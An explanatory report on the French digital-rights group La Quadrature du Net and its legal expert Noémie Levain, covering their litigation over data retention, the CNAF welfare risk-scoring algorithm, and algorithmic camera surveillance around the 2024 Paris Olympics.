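# Noémie Levain on welfare scoring, video surveillance and the EU AI Act

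## Who Noémie Levain is and how La Quadrature du Net works

Noémie Levain is a French legal specialist in surveillance and data protection. She works for La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights association that half a dozen activists started in 2008. The group's work covers the algorithms French welfare agencies use to pick claimants to check, software that analyses street-camera images, and the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence.

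*CJEU rulings v. French intelligence legislation* (Messaud and Levain, 2021) attacked a ruling of France's highest administrative court. Its author note introduced Levain as a privacy and technology lawyer at the Paris bar. She was then a member of La Quadrature du Net and worked on its strategic litigation, meaning lawsuits that aim to change the law beyond the case at hand. She later joined the salaried staff, and as of July 2026 the group's *About us* page gave both her and Bastien Le Querrec the title "legal expert".

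La Quadrature du Net's members debate and set its strategy, and its staff carry it out. Under its financial rules, the *Règlement financier* (2025), members are unpaid, and employees need a member's written approval to spend more than €1,000. So a text published under the group's name states the association's position, and Levain may have drafted all, some or none of it.

Levain is named as the author of the 2021 article and as the source of her remarks to journalists. heise online's *Olympics*, for example, cites her on Olympic metro cameras as the organisation's legal expert. La Quadrature du Net's briefs to parliament and activity reports are collective, and Ballast's *« En France, la surveillance de la population est extrêmement développée »* (2022) credits the interview answers to the association. Colleagues also speak for the group, including Félix Tréguer in TechRadar's *The 2024 Paris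 Olympics are gone* and Le Querrec, who testified under oath before a parliamentary inquiry in March 2026. An outside lawyer may sign its court filings. In *Observations complémentaires*, the barrister Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2021) argued the intelligence-law case for La Quadrature du Net and three other associations.

### The 2021 article on intelligence law

That case concerned connection data, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. French law required telecom operators to keep this data on all their users for a year. On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the highest court on matters of EU law, set strict limits on the practice. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, then had to apply those limits in its ruling of 21 April 2021. Three weeks later, Levain and her colleague Arthur Messaud published a reply on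 the website about:intel, in which they claimed that the French judges had deliberately misread the EU Court.

Messaud and Levain compare each condition the EU Court set with the corresponding French provision, and examine how the Conseil d'État handled the differences. The EU Court allowed a state to have everyone's data stored only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", and only under a time-limited instruction open to effective review. French law placed a permanent obligation to store data on all operators, for purposes that extended to ordinary offences and illegal file-sharing. The Conseil d'État found that France had faced a sufficient threat continuously since 2015, counting industrial espionage and radical political groups among the dangers. It also accepted standing legislation where the EU Court had asked for an instruction.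 Messaud and Levain object that an instruction is a different kind of legal act, individual and much narrower in scope.

Their argument about the "quick freeze" is probably the sharpest. The EU Court let authorities order operators to preserve data for a limited time to fight serious crime. The Conseil d'État allowed investigators to apply such orders to data that operators already hold for national security. The EU Court had refused to let states store everyone's data to fight crime, but on this reading the police can use that data anyway, provided it was stored for national security.

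The EU Court accepted the general storage of IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, for fighting serious crime. The Conseil d'État left it to a judge to decide, case by case, whether an offence is serious enough to justify access. Messaud and Levain argue that this check comes too late, because operators have already stored the whole population's addresses. They also list matters that the Conseil d'État declined to discuss, including the intelligence services' access to metadata for purposes such as promoting France's economic interests.

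*Connection data*, the Conseil d'État's own summary, explains that the judges considered targeted storage, the alternative the EU Court preferred, unworkable because nobody can designate in advance who will commit a crime or where. They declared general storage for criminal prosecutions unlawful, except for less sensitive data such as civil identity and IP addresses, and ordered the government to reassess the threat regularly. They also found that the opinions of the CNCTR, the commission that oversees the intelligence services, had to become binding, and gave the prime minister six months to change the rules. Messaud and Levain expected little from that last order, because the Conseil d'État had already approved an emergency procedure in which the commission hears of a measure up to 24 hours after the government authorises it.

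The charge of misreading has independent support. The legal scholar Rojszczak also concluded, in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, that the Conseil d'État's position distorts the EU Court's idea. It is harder to establish that the misreading was deliberate. The article's evidence of intent is that the Conseil d'État resolved nearly every doubt in favour of existing practice. But the Conseil d'État announced that it would check whether the EU limits endangered French constitutional requirements on security. It also refused the government's request to examine whether the EU Court had exceeded its powers. One can call that resistance to the EU Court without assuming that the judges misunderstood it or pretended to.

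The group shared Levain's position. In its first reaction, which its European umbrella network, EDRi, published as *France's highest court validates mass surveillance in the long term*, the group had already accused the Conseil d'État of disregarding European case law. The signed article develops that accusation point by point.

### From internet freedoms to surveillance

La Quadrature du Net began with a fight over the Hadopi copyright law, which set up an agency to warn internet subscribers whose connections were used for illegal file-sharing and to refer repeat cases to prosecutors. *Who are we?*, an older self-description, centres on the free circulation of knowledge and covers copyright, telecoms regulation and online privacy. The group became a formally declared association in 2013 and opened its membership more widely in early 2018.

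La Quadrature du Net's focus has since moved. Le Querrec told the inquiry that the group now devotes much of its work to digital surveillance in general, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 9* (2026). Of the 33 articles it published on its site in 2025, 11 dealt with surveillance and a law on drug trafficking, five with algorithmic video surveillance, and only two with large platforms and social media. In October 2026 the group went well beyond the internet with *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026), which attacks the policing of a protest movement that secondary-school pupils had started. It has also kept its older themes, and its late-2026 donation appeal asks for money to defend encryption and to free users from closed social networks.

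La Quadrature du Net is small for the number of issues it works on. According to its *2025 Activity Report*, it had 18 members and nine employees at the end of that year. Its annual budget is around €500,000. Donation campaigns bring in between €230,000 and €260,000 a year, which is no longer growing, and most of the rest comes from foundations, including the Fondation Charles Léopold Mayer, Limelight, Civitates and the Digital Freedom Fund. The group lost the support of the Open Society Foundations, one of its oldest funders, and closed 2025 with a deficit of €49,747.64. As a result, it let one fixed-term research and campaign post lapse.

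La Quadrature du Net restricts its funding to keep donors from steering its work. Companies together may supply at most 20% of the budget, and no company may give more than €10,000 a year. The group refuses money from large technology firms. It also takes no French public subsidies, because it will not sign the "republican commitment" that a 2021 law requires of subsidised associations, though it is open to European funds and French research grants. It aims to get no more than 40% of its budget from foundations, but probably exceeds that, based on its own figures. Some of this foundation money goes to particular cases. Digital Freedom Fund's *Discriminatory welfare risk-scoring algorithm* records grants for both the research and the litigation against the family benefits algorithm.

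### Getting documents and complaining to the CNIL

Much of the group's work on public algorithms starts with a request for documents. French law gives anyone the right to obtain documents that a public body holds, and since 2016 the statute has expressly included source code. The body may withhold or black out passages that would expose another person's private life or business secrets, harm state security, or hinder the detection of offences. It can also withhold preparatory papers until it has made the decision they relate to. If it refuses or does not answer within a month, the requester must apply to the CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, before going to court. The commission's opinion does not bind the public body.

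A benefits agency has an obvious reason to invoke the exception for detecting offences, since it can argue that publishing its criteria would help people cheat. Requests can still succeed, and Amnesty International's *France* (2024) recounts that La Quadrature du Net obtained versions of the source code behind the family benefits algorithm in 2023. In its account of 2025, the group complains of difficulties with its requests but reports new documents from the national health insurance fund.

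Once the group knows what an agency or company does with personal data, it can complain to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The CNIL can investigate, issue orders and impose fines. It enforces the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation, which requires a legal basis and a defined purpose for using personal data and forbids collecting more than that purpose needs. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Agencies can often reply that an official makes the final decision. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), has questioned how substantial the human involvement is in decisions classed as only "partially automated".

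Filing a complaint takes few resources, but the outcome depends on the regulator. In 2018 the group gathered 10,000 people behind a series of GDPR complaints against large technology companies. Eight years later, Le Querrec told the inquiry that Microsoft had received a penalty and Amazon had received one of more than €740 million. A Luxembourg court had just annulled Amazon's penalty on a procedural ground, while accepting that the company broke the rules. The remaining complaints had gone to the Irish authority and produced nothing. Under the GDPR, the regulator of the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Le Querrec called the regulation sound but its enforcement deficient.

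### Going to court

Challenges to public authorities go to the administrative courts. Local disputes start in an administrative tribunal and can be appealed to a regional court. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, hears challenges to national decrees directly and also advises the government on draft laws.

The group usually begins with a letter asking the authority to repeal a measure. If the authority refuses or doesn't reply, which counts as a refusal, the group asks the court to annul that refusal. If the outcome depends on EU law, the judges can suspend the case and put questions to the EU Court. In the connection-data case, according to the Conseil d'État (2021), the prime minister never answered a request to repeal the storage rules. The judges suspended the resulting case in July 2018 and decided it almost three years later.

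The lawsuit that a coalition filed in October 2024 against the family benefits algorithm follows the same pattern. The complaint, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, challenges the national fund's decision to score claimants, which the fund had refused to withdraw. The applicants first argue that they have a sufficient interest to sue and that the Conseil d'État has jurisdiction. They then present their substantive grounds, which include the lack of a legal basis, disproportionate use of personal data, and discrimination.

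The group's court victories tend to be late and partial. It challenged the government's 2024 blocking of TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. The Conseil d'État rejected the urgent application and annulled the blocking only in April 2025, too late to help users. It also accepted that the government may block a platform in some circumstances. The litigation over Hadopi, the system the group came together in 2008 to fight, began in August 2019 and took even longer. The EU Court's 2024 answer went largely against the group, since it allowed the authorities in principle to link IP addresses to names without prior independent review. The Conseil d'État nonetheless annulled part of the refusal to repeal the data-processing decree on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of State issued ruling in lawsuit partially annulling refusal*.

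### Parliament and public campaigns

The group writes to legislators before they vote on a bill. La Quadrature du Net (2023) sent all members of parliament a brief that explained how automated camera analysis works and argued for rejecting the Olympics bill's article on it. Two years later, La Quadrature du Net's *Note sur la proposition de loi* (2025) urged the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, to reject the drug-trafficking bill, arguing that its surveillance powers reached far beyond drug trafficking. Parliament adopted most of the provisions the group objected to.

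A bill can still fail at the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews laws against the constitution. Members of parliament can refer a law to it before the law takes effect, and parties to a lawsuit can raise a constitutional question afterwards. An association cannot refer a new law, so it has to persuade politicians to do it. The Conseil can also strike out a clause on narrow grounds. In April 2025 it rejected an extension of the camera experiment because the clause did not belong in a transport bill. That left the government free to try again in another bill, which it did that summer.

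The group also runs public campaigns. In 2025 it tried a quicker, less laborious format for opposing bills, named "yet another shitty law", and judged that it drew about as much attention as the older format. Other campaigns depend on alliances, which take time to assemble. Technopolice links local groups that oppose police technology in their cities, and Hiatus is a coalition against the spread of AI that the group launched in early 2025. For the benefits lawsuit, first contacts took place in late 2023, joint work began in spring 2024, and the case was filed that October with 15 organisations taking part. Ten more joined later.

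## How French welfare agencies score claimants

France's local family benefits offices, the CAF, pay family, housing, disability and low-income benefits to 13.8 million households a month. Every month CNAF, the national fund that runs them, gives each household a risk score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the household's file is to contain a large overpayment. CAF staff use the score to choose some of the households they check. La Quadrature du Net calls it a "suspicion score". In the court complaint that Amnesty International published, the applicants put the number of people affected at 32.3 million.

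Not every overpayment involves fraud. Claimants have to declare their income, work and household members under complicated rules, and they make mistakes. Only 7% of the checks prompted by the score in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud, according to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), which describes the current model.

### How the group obtained the code

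The CNIL authorised the system in March 2010. By late 2022, the group's request for the source code had reached the CADA, the commission on access to documents. In March 2023, CNAF handed over parts of old versions of the code. The group published its analysis on 27 November 2023. The member of parliament Couturier recalled the publication in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, when asking the government what it would do for the people affected.

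The variables and weights the group obtained came from the 2010 and 2014 versions. CNAF had replaced these in late 2019 with a model built in 2018, whose code it refused to release. So the group's best-documented criticism concerned software that CAF offices no longer used, although the applicants had a technical manual for the 2018 model.

On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code and weights of a new model, which went into service that month. In *Mémoire en observations*, the applicants' brief of 30 January, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh writes that on 20 January CNAF was still defending the secrecy of the current code before the Conseil d'État and did not mention the publication. The group asked for the 2018 code on 28 January.

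Bastien Le Querrec spoke for the group when the coalition announced its new members in January 2026, and Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh signed the brief. The arguments below are therefore the coalition's, though Levain may have helped prepare them.

### From random checks to a score

Each year CAF staff check 6,000 files drawn at random. CNAF built the 2026 model on two years of these checks, or 12,000 files covering October 2021 to March 2023. The random draw matters because a model trained on files that inspectors already found suspicious would tend to reproduce their suspicions. CNAF also freezes the weights for several years, so later checks do not feed back into the model.

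CNAF then defined the model's target as overpayments that totalled at least €600 and had lasted at least six months. Of the sampled files, 18% contained one. This definition already favours households that receive smaller benefits. Someone who receives €80 a month can hardly accumulate a €600 overpayment in six months, and CNAF acknowledges that larger benefits "mechanically" increase the risk.

The definition also leaves out underpayments, although they make up a quarter of the amount that CAF checks correct. CNAF says it excludes them because most get corrected anyway. It estimates that 10% of underpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60% of overpayments.

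CNAF then chose the variables, excluding sex, address and nationality, along with earlier checks, disputes and behaviour such as logging in to the CAF website. It was willing to include disability benefits, since the rules for them can explain errors, but they did not improve the prediction enough to stay in. This differs from La Quadrature du Net's account of the earlier system. *Fight against algorithmic social control*, which the group published in about 2024, lists disabled people, poor people and women raising a child alone among those whom CAF offices check too much.

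The model itself is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x stands for a fact about the household, usually 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. Each b is the weight of that fact, and b₀ is a constant. CNAF publishes the weights as odds ratios, which equal e^b. The odds are the probability that there is a large overpayment divided by the probability that there isn't, and an odds ratio of 2 doubles them. The applicants gave the court the odds ratios of the 2010 and 2014 versions too, so those were presumably the same type of model.

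There are in fact two models in use at the moment, because of a reform. Since March 2025, or October 2024 in five pilot offices, the quarterly income declarations for RSA (the minimum income benefit) and for the in-work benefit called *prime d'activité* arrive already filled in with data from employers and social security bodies. That should remove many errors. Model 1, with 17 variables, covers the months before the reform, and model 2, with 11, covers the months after it. CNAF combines them in proportion to time over the last 24 months:

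final score = (months before × score 1 + months after × score 2) / 24

In January 2026 model 2 counted for about ten of the 24 months in most of France. Model 1 disappears in March 2027.

### Two invented households

The table compares two households. The first is a lone mother with an eight-year-old. She earns 80% of the full-time minimum wage and receives €600 a month in benefits, including €260 of in-work benefit. The second is a couple with two young children. Both parents work, and they earn more than twice the minimum wage and receive only basic child benefit of less than €155 a month. Every variable missing from the table has an odds ratio of 1 for both households.

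| Variable | Lone mother, model 1 | Lone mother, model 2 | Couple, model 1 | Couple, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' work situation | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total monthly benefits | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| In-work benefit | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Income | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Maintenance question in quarterly declarations | 1.9 | not used | 1 | not used |
| Product | 8.5 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

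The mother's odds of a large overpayment are about 21 times the couple's in model 1 and about 15 times in model 2. Calculating the actual probabilities also requires the constant b₀. If the couple's probability were 2%, for example, the mother's would be about 30% in model 1 and 23% in model 2.

The lone parent's score is high mainly because she receives a benefit that depends on frequent income declarations. Lone parenthood itself doesn't raise her score, since a single adult has the neutral value of 1, below the 1.3 for a couple in which the partner doesn't work.

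If she lost her job and started receiving more than €560 a month in RSA, with total benefits still below €1,400, her product would fall to 5.1 in model 1 and 1.8 in model 2. This fits CNAF's statement that households with no income make fewer mistakes than those with low and irregular earnings. Model 2 has no variable for RSA payments, although moving on and off RSA still raises the score.

In model 2, correcting the pre-filled income figures carries the heaviest weight, equal to that for total benefits above €1,400 a month. The model multiplies the odds by 2.9 if a claimant lowers the figures by more than €150 a month on average in at least two quarterly declarations and the specialist unit has not examined the corrections. In the minutes of its ethics committee for October 2025, CNAF (2025) described such corrections as rare and usually wrong. But the 12,000 sampled files predate pre-filling,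 so none of them contains such a correction. CNAF apparently estimated the weight from gaps between what claimants had declared and what employers had reported. Someone who once forgot to declare a wage may behave quite differently from someone who sees a wrong figure on a form and changes it.

### From the score to an inspection

CAF inspectors work from a list of files ranked from highest score to lowest. They can skip a high-scoring file because they also use other information and plan an efficient route for home visits. After one of these checks, CAF offices had to wait 12 or 18 months before checking the same claimant again, and CNAF set the interval at 24 months from March 2026.

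CNAF stresses that scoring is a small part of its work. The score led to 166,000 checks in 2024, less than 1% of the 31.5 million that CAF offices carried out. However, 92% of those 31.5 million were automatic corrections after data exchanges with other bodies. The score led to 46% of the 91,000 home visits and other on-site checks, which are far more intrusive.

The number of score-based checks has fallen by about a third since 2021, when there were 254,158. It may rise again, because CNAF expects pre-filling to free staff to do such checks and investigate serious fraud. CAF offices detected more than €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million, according to CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026).

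Staff can also open a check without a score. La Quadrature du Net (2026) sued in November over several thousand CAF checks a year that police officers request through local anti-fraud committees. The group says an officer's suspicion is enough to trigger a check. A former inspector told the group that colleagues also phone police contacts to ask what police files contain about a claimant, or who owns a car parked outside the home of someone who claims to live alone. The lawsuit challenges the protocols for these exchanges and the legislation behind them, and is separate from the case against the algorithm.

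Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits fully automated decisions, may apply if no person really decides whom to check. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision. The applicants apply the same reasoning to CNAF's score. CNAF replies that the score is not a decision and that inspectors don't see the number.

The applicants' best evidence comes from CNAF's own ethics committee. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh quotes its minutes for 4 November 2025, which record that inspectors check the top 1% of files "almost exhaustively". The committee also heard at that meeting that if judges found the score decisive, there was a real risk they would treat the process as automated despite the human step (CNAF, 2025).

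The applicants go too far when they add that a score with no significant effect on checks would still be unlawful because it would be unnecessary. A ranking can help inspectors without determining whom they check. For the top 1%, though, inspectors seem to exercise little choice.

### The discrimination argument

A French law of 27 May 2008 prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex, family situation, disability, nationality and economic vulnerability. A rule that looks neutral is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people at a particular disadvantage on one of these grounds, unless it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means.

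The evidence of disadvantage comes from an internal study that CNAF's statistics department completed in October 2025. The statisticians took all claimants in 2024 and compared the 5% with the highest scores to the whole population, under both the 2018 model and the new one. By Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's account, the following groups are over-represented at the top under the new model, as they were under the old one:

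- recipients of RSA, in-work benefit, housing benefit and several family benefits, including the allowance for disabled children
- households that receive more than three benefits or more than €600 a month
- households with an unemployed adult, or with income between zero and one minimum wage
- families with children and lone parents, especially lone mothers
- couples with one or two foreign partners, and households with an adult from outside the EU

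CNAF removed sex and nationality from the variables, but lone mothers and non-EU nationals still get high scores more often. Income, benefits and family circumstances differ between groups, so a model can score the groups differently without including the protected characteristic. The law on indirect discrimination is meant to address such cases.

CNAF told the court that the study was not reliable or significant. It also objected to the study's use in the case, but it had given the study to its ethics committee, on which some of the applicants sit, without marking it confidential. The applicants answer that a study of every claimant can't have sampling error. They also calculate that score-based checks reached about 1.9% of households in 2021, nearly all of them in the top 5% by score. Inspectors don't follow the list exactly, so each group is not necessarily over-represented among the people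 checked. But they work through the top 1% so thoroughly that it would be surprising if the pattern disappeared.

The coalition went further in La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), writing that the study "recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects". Over-representation alone does not establish discrimination, since the judges must still consider whether CNAF can justify the disparity.

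CNAF argues that the score follows the real risk. The random checks support this: they found a large, lasting overpayment in 42% of files with more than €250 a month of in-work benefit, against 11% of those with none, and in 37% of files with more than €560 a month of RSA, against 15% of those without RSA. CNAF adds that it has limited staff and that random selection would lead to more checks on households with no income. The applicants reply that no legitimate aim justifies the over-representation, and report that the Défenseur des droits, the rights ombudsman, took the same view in its observations to the court.

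Paying people the correct amount seems a legitimate aim, so the harder question is whether the unequal treatment is necessary. An accurate score can still be unlawful if a less unequal method would work nearly as well. CNAF plans to compare its model with two such methods, a random draw and a ranking by amount of benefit, but only after putting the model into service. Its January note gives an 18% success rate for a random draw but no matching figure for the files the model ranks highest. Without that figure, nobody outside CNAF can judge how much accuracy the unequal treatment adds. The applicants argue that the GDPR puts the burden of proof on CNAF.

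They also allege *direct* discrimination. They argue that CNAF may use family situation or income to calculate a benefit, but that it treats people less favourably when it uses the same facts to raise their score. CNAF answers that it cannot calculate benefits without these facts. It concedes that several variables reflect people's economic situation but says they are necessary and appropriate.

Some of the applicants' examples are weaker than others. They cite the odds ratio of 1.9 for maintenance payments as an example of discrimination by family situation, but the ratio is the same whether claimants declare that they receive maintenance or that they don't, so the variable probably just identifies people who file quarterly declarations. In their December 2025 reply, which the national association of social workers (ANAS) has put online, they also claim that targeting lone-parent families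 is direct sex discrimination. That claim is difficult to apply to the new model, which has no lone-parent variable.

### Case 498440 before the Conseil d'État

The 15 organisations that sued in October 2024 include La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France, the disability association APF France handicap and the migrants' rights group Gisti. The ten that joined in January 2026 include three trade union bodies, the digital-rights network EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and the European anti-racism network ENAR. Le Querrec argued that this range of organisations was a reason for the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU Court, which could give an answer valid across Europe.

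The new model complicated the case because the applicants had challenged CNAF's implied refusal of September 2024 to abandon the system, when the 2018 model was still in use. They had never seen that model's weights. In their January brief, they therefore added a fallback request. If the judges decline to annul the original refusal, the applicants want them to end it from 1 January 2026, on the ground that the new model has made it unlawful. A Conseil d'État ruling of November 2021 allows French administrative judges to take later changes into account in this way.

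The coalition said the written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026 and that it expected a hearing that spring. It is unclear whether the hearing took place or whether the judges have ruled.

### Unemployment, health and farm workers' agencies

Much less is known about the other agencies, and most of it comes from *Fight against algorithmic social control*. La Quadrature du Net says there that agencies across the French welfare system score claimants, but its evidence varies widely between agencies.

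Assurance maladie, the public health insurer, is the best documented of the three after CNAF. In 2010 it experimented with a score for low-income beneficiaries, and from 2014 it developed tools to detect "atypical profiles" among doctors, nurses and other health professionals. It holds health data on more than 69 million people. The group considers it one of the most advanced agencies in this field but says the full extent of its scoring is hard to measure because its managers resist disclosure.

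France Travail, the unemployment agency then called Pôle emploi, began using data mining to look for benefit fraud in 2014, following the CAF's example. The first trial apparently failed to convince its managers, and new ones followed in the early 2020s. The agency assured the group that it used algorithms only to detect scams such as identity theft and forged documents, not to check whether people were looking for work. The group was waiting for documents to confirm this. A tool that looks for forged payslips raises different issues from one that ranks every claimant, so the CAF findings can't simply be applied to France Travail.

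The evidence is most limited for the MSA, which runs social security for farm workers. The group lists it among the agencies that assign risk scores but does not describe a model, its variables or the people it covers.

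## Automated camera surveillance in French cities and at the 2024 Olympics

Algorithmic video surveillance is software that analyses camera images and alerts staff when it detects an event from a preset list. Like CNAF's score, it directs their attention, and they decide what to do. French towns and transport operators were already using it when the government proposed a legal framework for the 2024 Paris Olympics. Levain and her colleagues predicted that this "experiment" would outlast the Games. Under a law parliament passed in July 2026, it now runs until 2030.

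### From camera feed to alert

Technopolice's *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), a brief to members of parliament prepared with help from the research engineer Julien Girard, explains the technique. Developers collect a very large number of images, label what they show, and train a model to find the statistical features that distinguish the categories. A model for recognising scooters also needs pictures of cyclists, so that it learns what isn't a scooter. The trained model sorts what appears in each image into categories such as person, vehicle or suitcase.

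The software then applies a rule to these detections to identify an event. For abandoned luggage, it might detect a suitcase and the people near it, follow them from one image to the next, and measure how long the suitcase stays put with nobody close by. When that time passes a threshold, an alert appears in the control room, and an operator looks at the picture and decides whether to send someone. The rule for a forbidden zone is simpler, since a technician marks the area on the image and the software reports anyone who enters it.

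Someone has to choose the training images, the labels and the threshold. If the software waits only a short time before flagging luggage, it raises more false alarms, but if it waits longer, it misses more real cases. The group objects that private companies make most of these choices and so define what counts as normal behaviour in a public place.

Police can also use the same detections on recorded footage, for example to find every man in a yellow T-shirt and black trousers who passed through an area in the last 24 hours, or to condense days of video into a few minutes. Technopolice argues that the distinction between live and recorded use makes no technical sense, because the algorithms work the same way. The distinction matters a great deal in law, however, because the Olympics law allowed only live analysis.

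### Does it process biometric data?

Facial recognition identifies someone by measuring their face and comparing the measurements with stored ones. Event detection doesn't need a name or a face. In *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?*, the regulator CNIL treats facial recognition as a separate danger because it identifies individuals from particularly sensitive data and threatens anonymity in public places.

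The group nonetheless says that event detection processes biometric data, which EU law protects more strictly than ordinary personal data. The law defines biometric data as data that results from specific technical processing, concerns a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and makes it possible to identify that person uniquely. Software that analyses how people move meets the first two conditions fairly easily, and the dispute is over the third. The group reads "identify" broadly to include singling a person out and following them, even if nobody knows their name.

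It seems hard to maintain that *all* algorithmic video surveillance is biometric. Following one man through a station by his build and gait does single him out. Searching for a yellow T-shirt is a less clear case, because clothes are not a bodily characteristic. Counting a crowd or detecting a fire doesn't single anyone out.

However, moving from one technology to the other may be easy. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026) reported in October that Toulouse had tested a contested analysis program. The article quotes a speaker who imagines a future law allowing live searches for a person from a photograph in a terrorism case, and says they are ready "from a technological point of view". If that is right, the law is the main thing keeping such cameras from recognising people.

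### The Technopolice campaign

La Quadrature du Net launched the Technopolice campaign in 2019. The campaign links local groups and runs a public forum and a platform where anyone can file documents on police technology. When announcing its 2024 campaign against automated surveillance cameras, La Quadrature du Net claimed that police, local authorities and transport operators were using hundreds of these systems illegally.

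That number is the group's own, but the underlying claim has some official support. In *Rapport d'information*, the Senate's review of the Olympics law, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) acknowledge that transport operators and local authorities had been using such software before 2023 and that its legality was uncertain. Opposition members went further in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), saying that some towns had equipped themselves illegally and that public authorities had no real control over algorithms that companies design and run.

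To find the lawful uses, the group built Attrap'Surveillance, a tool that searches the orders published by prefects, the state's local representatives. It found the first orders authorising camera analysis in mid-April 2024. The method depends on prompt publication, but at the start of the Olympic events, the Paris police prefecture published its order five days after it had begun using the software. The prefecture blamed the delay on an internal malfunction.

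No prefect's order covered Prevent PCP, an EU-subsidised procurement project that brought together the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and a panel of companies to test the detection of abandoned luggage in large stations. The project used cameras at Gare du Nord and Gare de Lyon in Paris, and later at Marseille-Saint-Charles. The Technopolice group in Marseille uncovered much of the information about the project, and La Quadrature du Net complained to the CNIL in May 2024.

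The group says the software finds abandoned luggage by identifying and tracking its owner. This is probably the best example for the biometric argument, because the software can only recognise a bag without its owner by following a particular person. The complaint also had a political purpose. The group wanted to show that SNCF, RATP and the supplier ChapsVision, which were all involved in the official Olympic experiment, were running other systems with no legal basis.

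The group won a case against Moirans, a small town near Grenoble that used Briefcam, a program for searching and condensing recorded footage. The Grenoble administrative tribunal ruled in January 2025 that this use was unlawful. The ruling applies only to Moirans and doesn't bind other courts, but opponents elsewhere can cite it. It didn't affect the Olympic experiment, because that rested on a separate law and involved live images.

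### The law of 19 May 2023

Article 10 of *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* allowed algorithms to analyse images from public surveillance cameras and drones, but only to secure sports, recreational or cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The permission ran until 31 March 2025. The software could cover the venues and their surroundings, public transport, and the roads leading there. Concerts, football matches and Christmas markets could qualify, as well as the Olympics. A decree of August 2023 listed eight situations the software could look for.

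The police, the gendarmerie, fire services, municipal police and the security services of SNCF and RATP could use it, under these conditions:

- The law banned biometric identification and facial recognition, and any linking of the software with other files of personal data.
- Staff had to remain in control, and an alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual.
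- The state chose the software, and a prefect had to authorise each use for up to a month, renewable.
- The authorities had to inform the public, the CNIL supervised, and a committee with an independent chair had to evaluate the results.

The CNIL adds that developers could keep images for up to a year to design the software, and that recordings of alerts stay on file for a year.

More than sixty members of parliament referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel on 17 April 2023. The group and four other associations argued against the camera provision in a joint submission, OLN (2023). In *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the provision, with a reservation on how to interpret it. The law said that a prefect *could* end an authorisation once the reasons for it no longer applied, but the judges held that the prefect must do so immediately.

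### Levain's two arguments

Levain told the BBC in 2023 that earlier host countries had introduced special security measures for their Games, and that these had then become normal practice. She also argued that even without facial recognition, the software lets the state analyse people's bodies and behaviour and judge them suspicious, so leaving it out did not make the decisive difference. In Wired, she said the software multiplies how much the police can watch.

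Her colleagues also made the first argument. In the January 2023 brief, the group told parliament that nobody would abandon the technology after 2025. It cited the precedent of the "black boxes", algorithms that the intelligence services use to scan communications data, which also began as a temporary measure. Félix Tréguer told TechRadar that each large event serves to legitimise controversial practices that then remain in place.

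The government responded to privacy concerns by saying that the system recognises situations, not people. Wintics, whose software the Paris police, SNCF and RATP used, told Context in *Paris prepares for Olympics with new tech* that the software could detect only the eight listed events and that its design ruled out facial recognition. On the charge that the Games were a pretext, Laanstra-Corn and Sewell (2024) summarise the official view in *Algorithmic Surveillance Takes the Stage at the Paris Olympics* as being that exceptional situations require exceptional means.

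The reply about situations addresses identification, but it doesn't really answer Levain's point about scale. Context reports that French police and gendarmes monitor about 90,000 cameras. No staff could watch them all, but software can, and it sends selected moments to a small team. That changes what it is like to be in public even if the system never identifies anyone. In a July 2022 opinion that the senators quote, the CNIL similarly said that detecting suspicious behaviour by algorithm changes both the degree and the nature of remote surveillance, and therefore needs a law. Several of the listed situations are also things a person does, such as falling over or walking the wrong way.

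The argument that exceptional measures become normal is a prediction, so later events can test it.

### What the software managed to detect

The independent evaluation committee, led by Christian Vigouroux, counted 47 uses of the software at about 30 events, in some 70 places, with around 800 cameras. The total cost was about €0.9 million, or roughly €19,000 per use. The software ran for 29 days during the Olympics and Paralympics, but other events rarely lasted more than two or three days. TechRadar, citing Le Monde, reported 200 cameras in and around Paris for the Olympics, plus up to 300 in 46 metro stations.

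Dumont and de La Gontrie drew on the committee's work and their own hearings in February 2025. They found that performance varied greatly between the eight events:

| Event | Performance |
|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden zone | Generally satisfactory |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Generally satisfactory |
| Overcrowding | Generally satisfactory |
| Crowd movements | Uncertain, with very few alerts |
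| Abandoned objects | Uneven |
| Weapons | Uneven, and tested only in Cannes |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory |
| Start of a fire | Very unsatisfactory |

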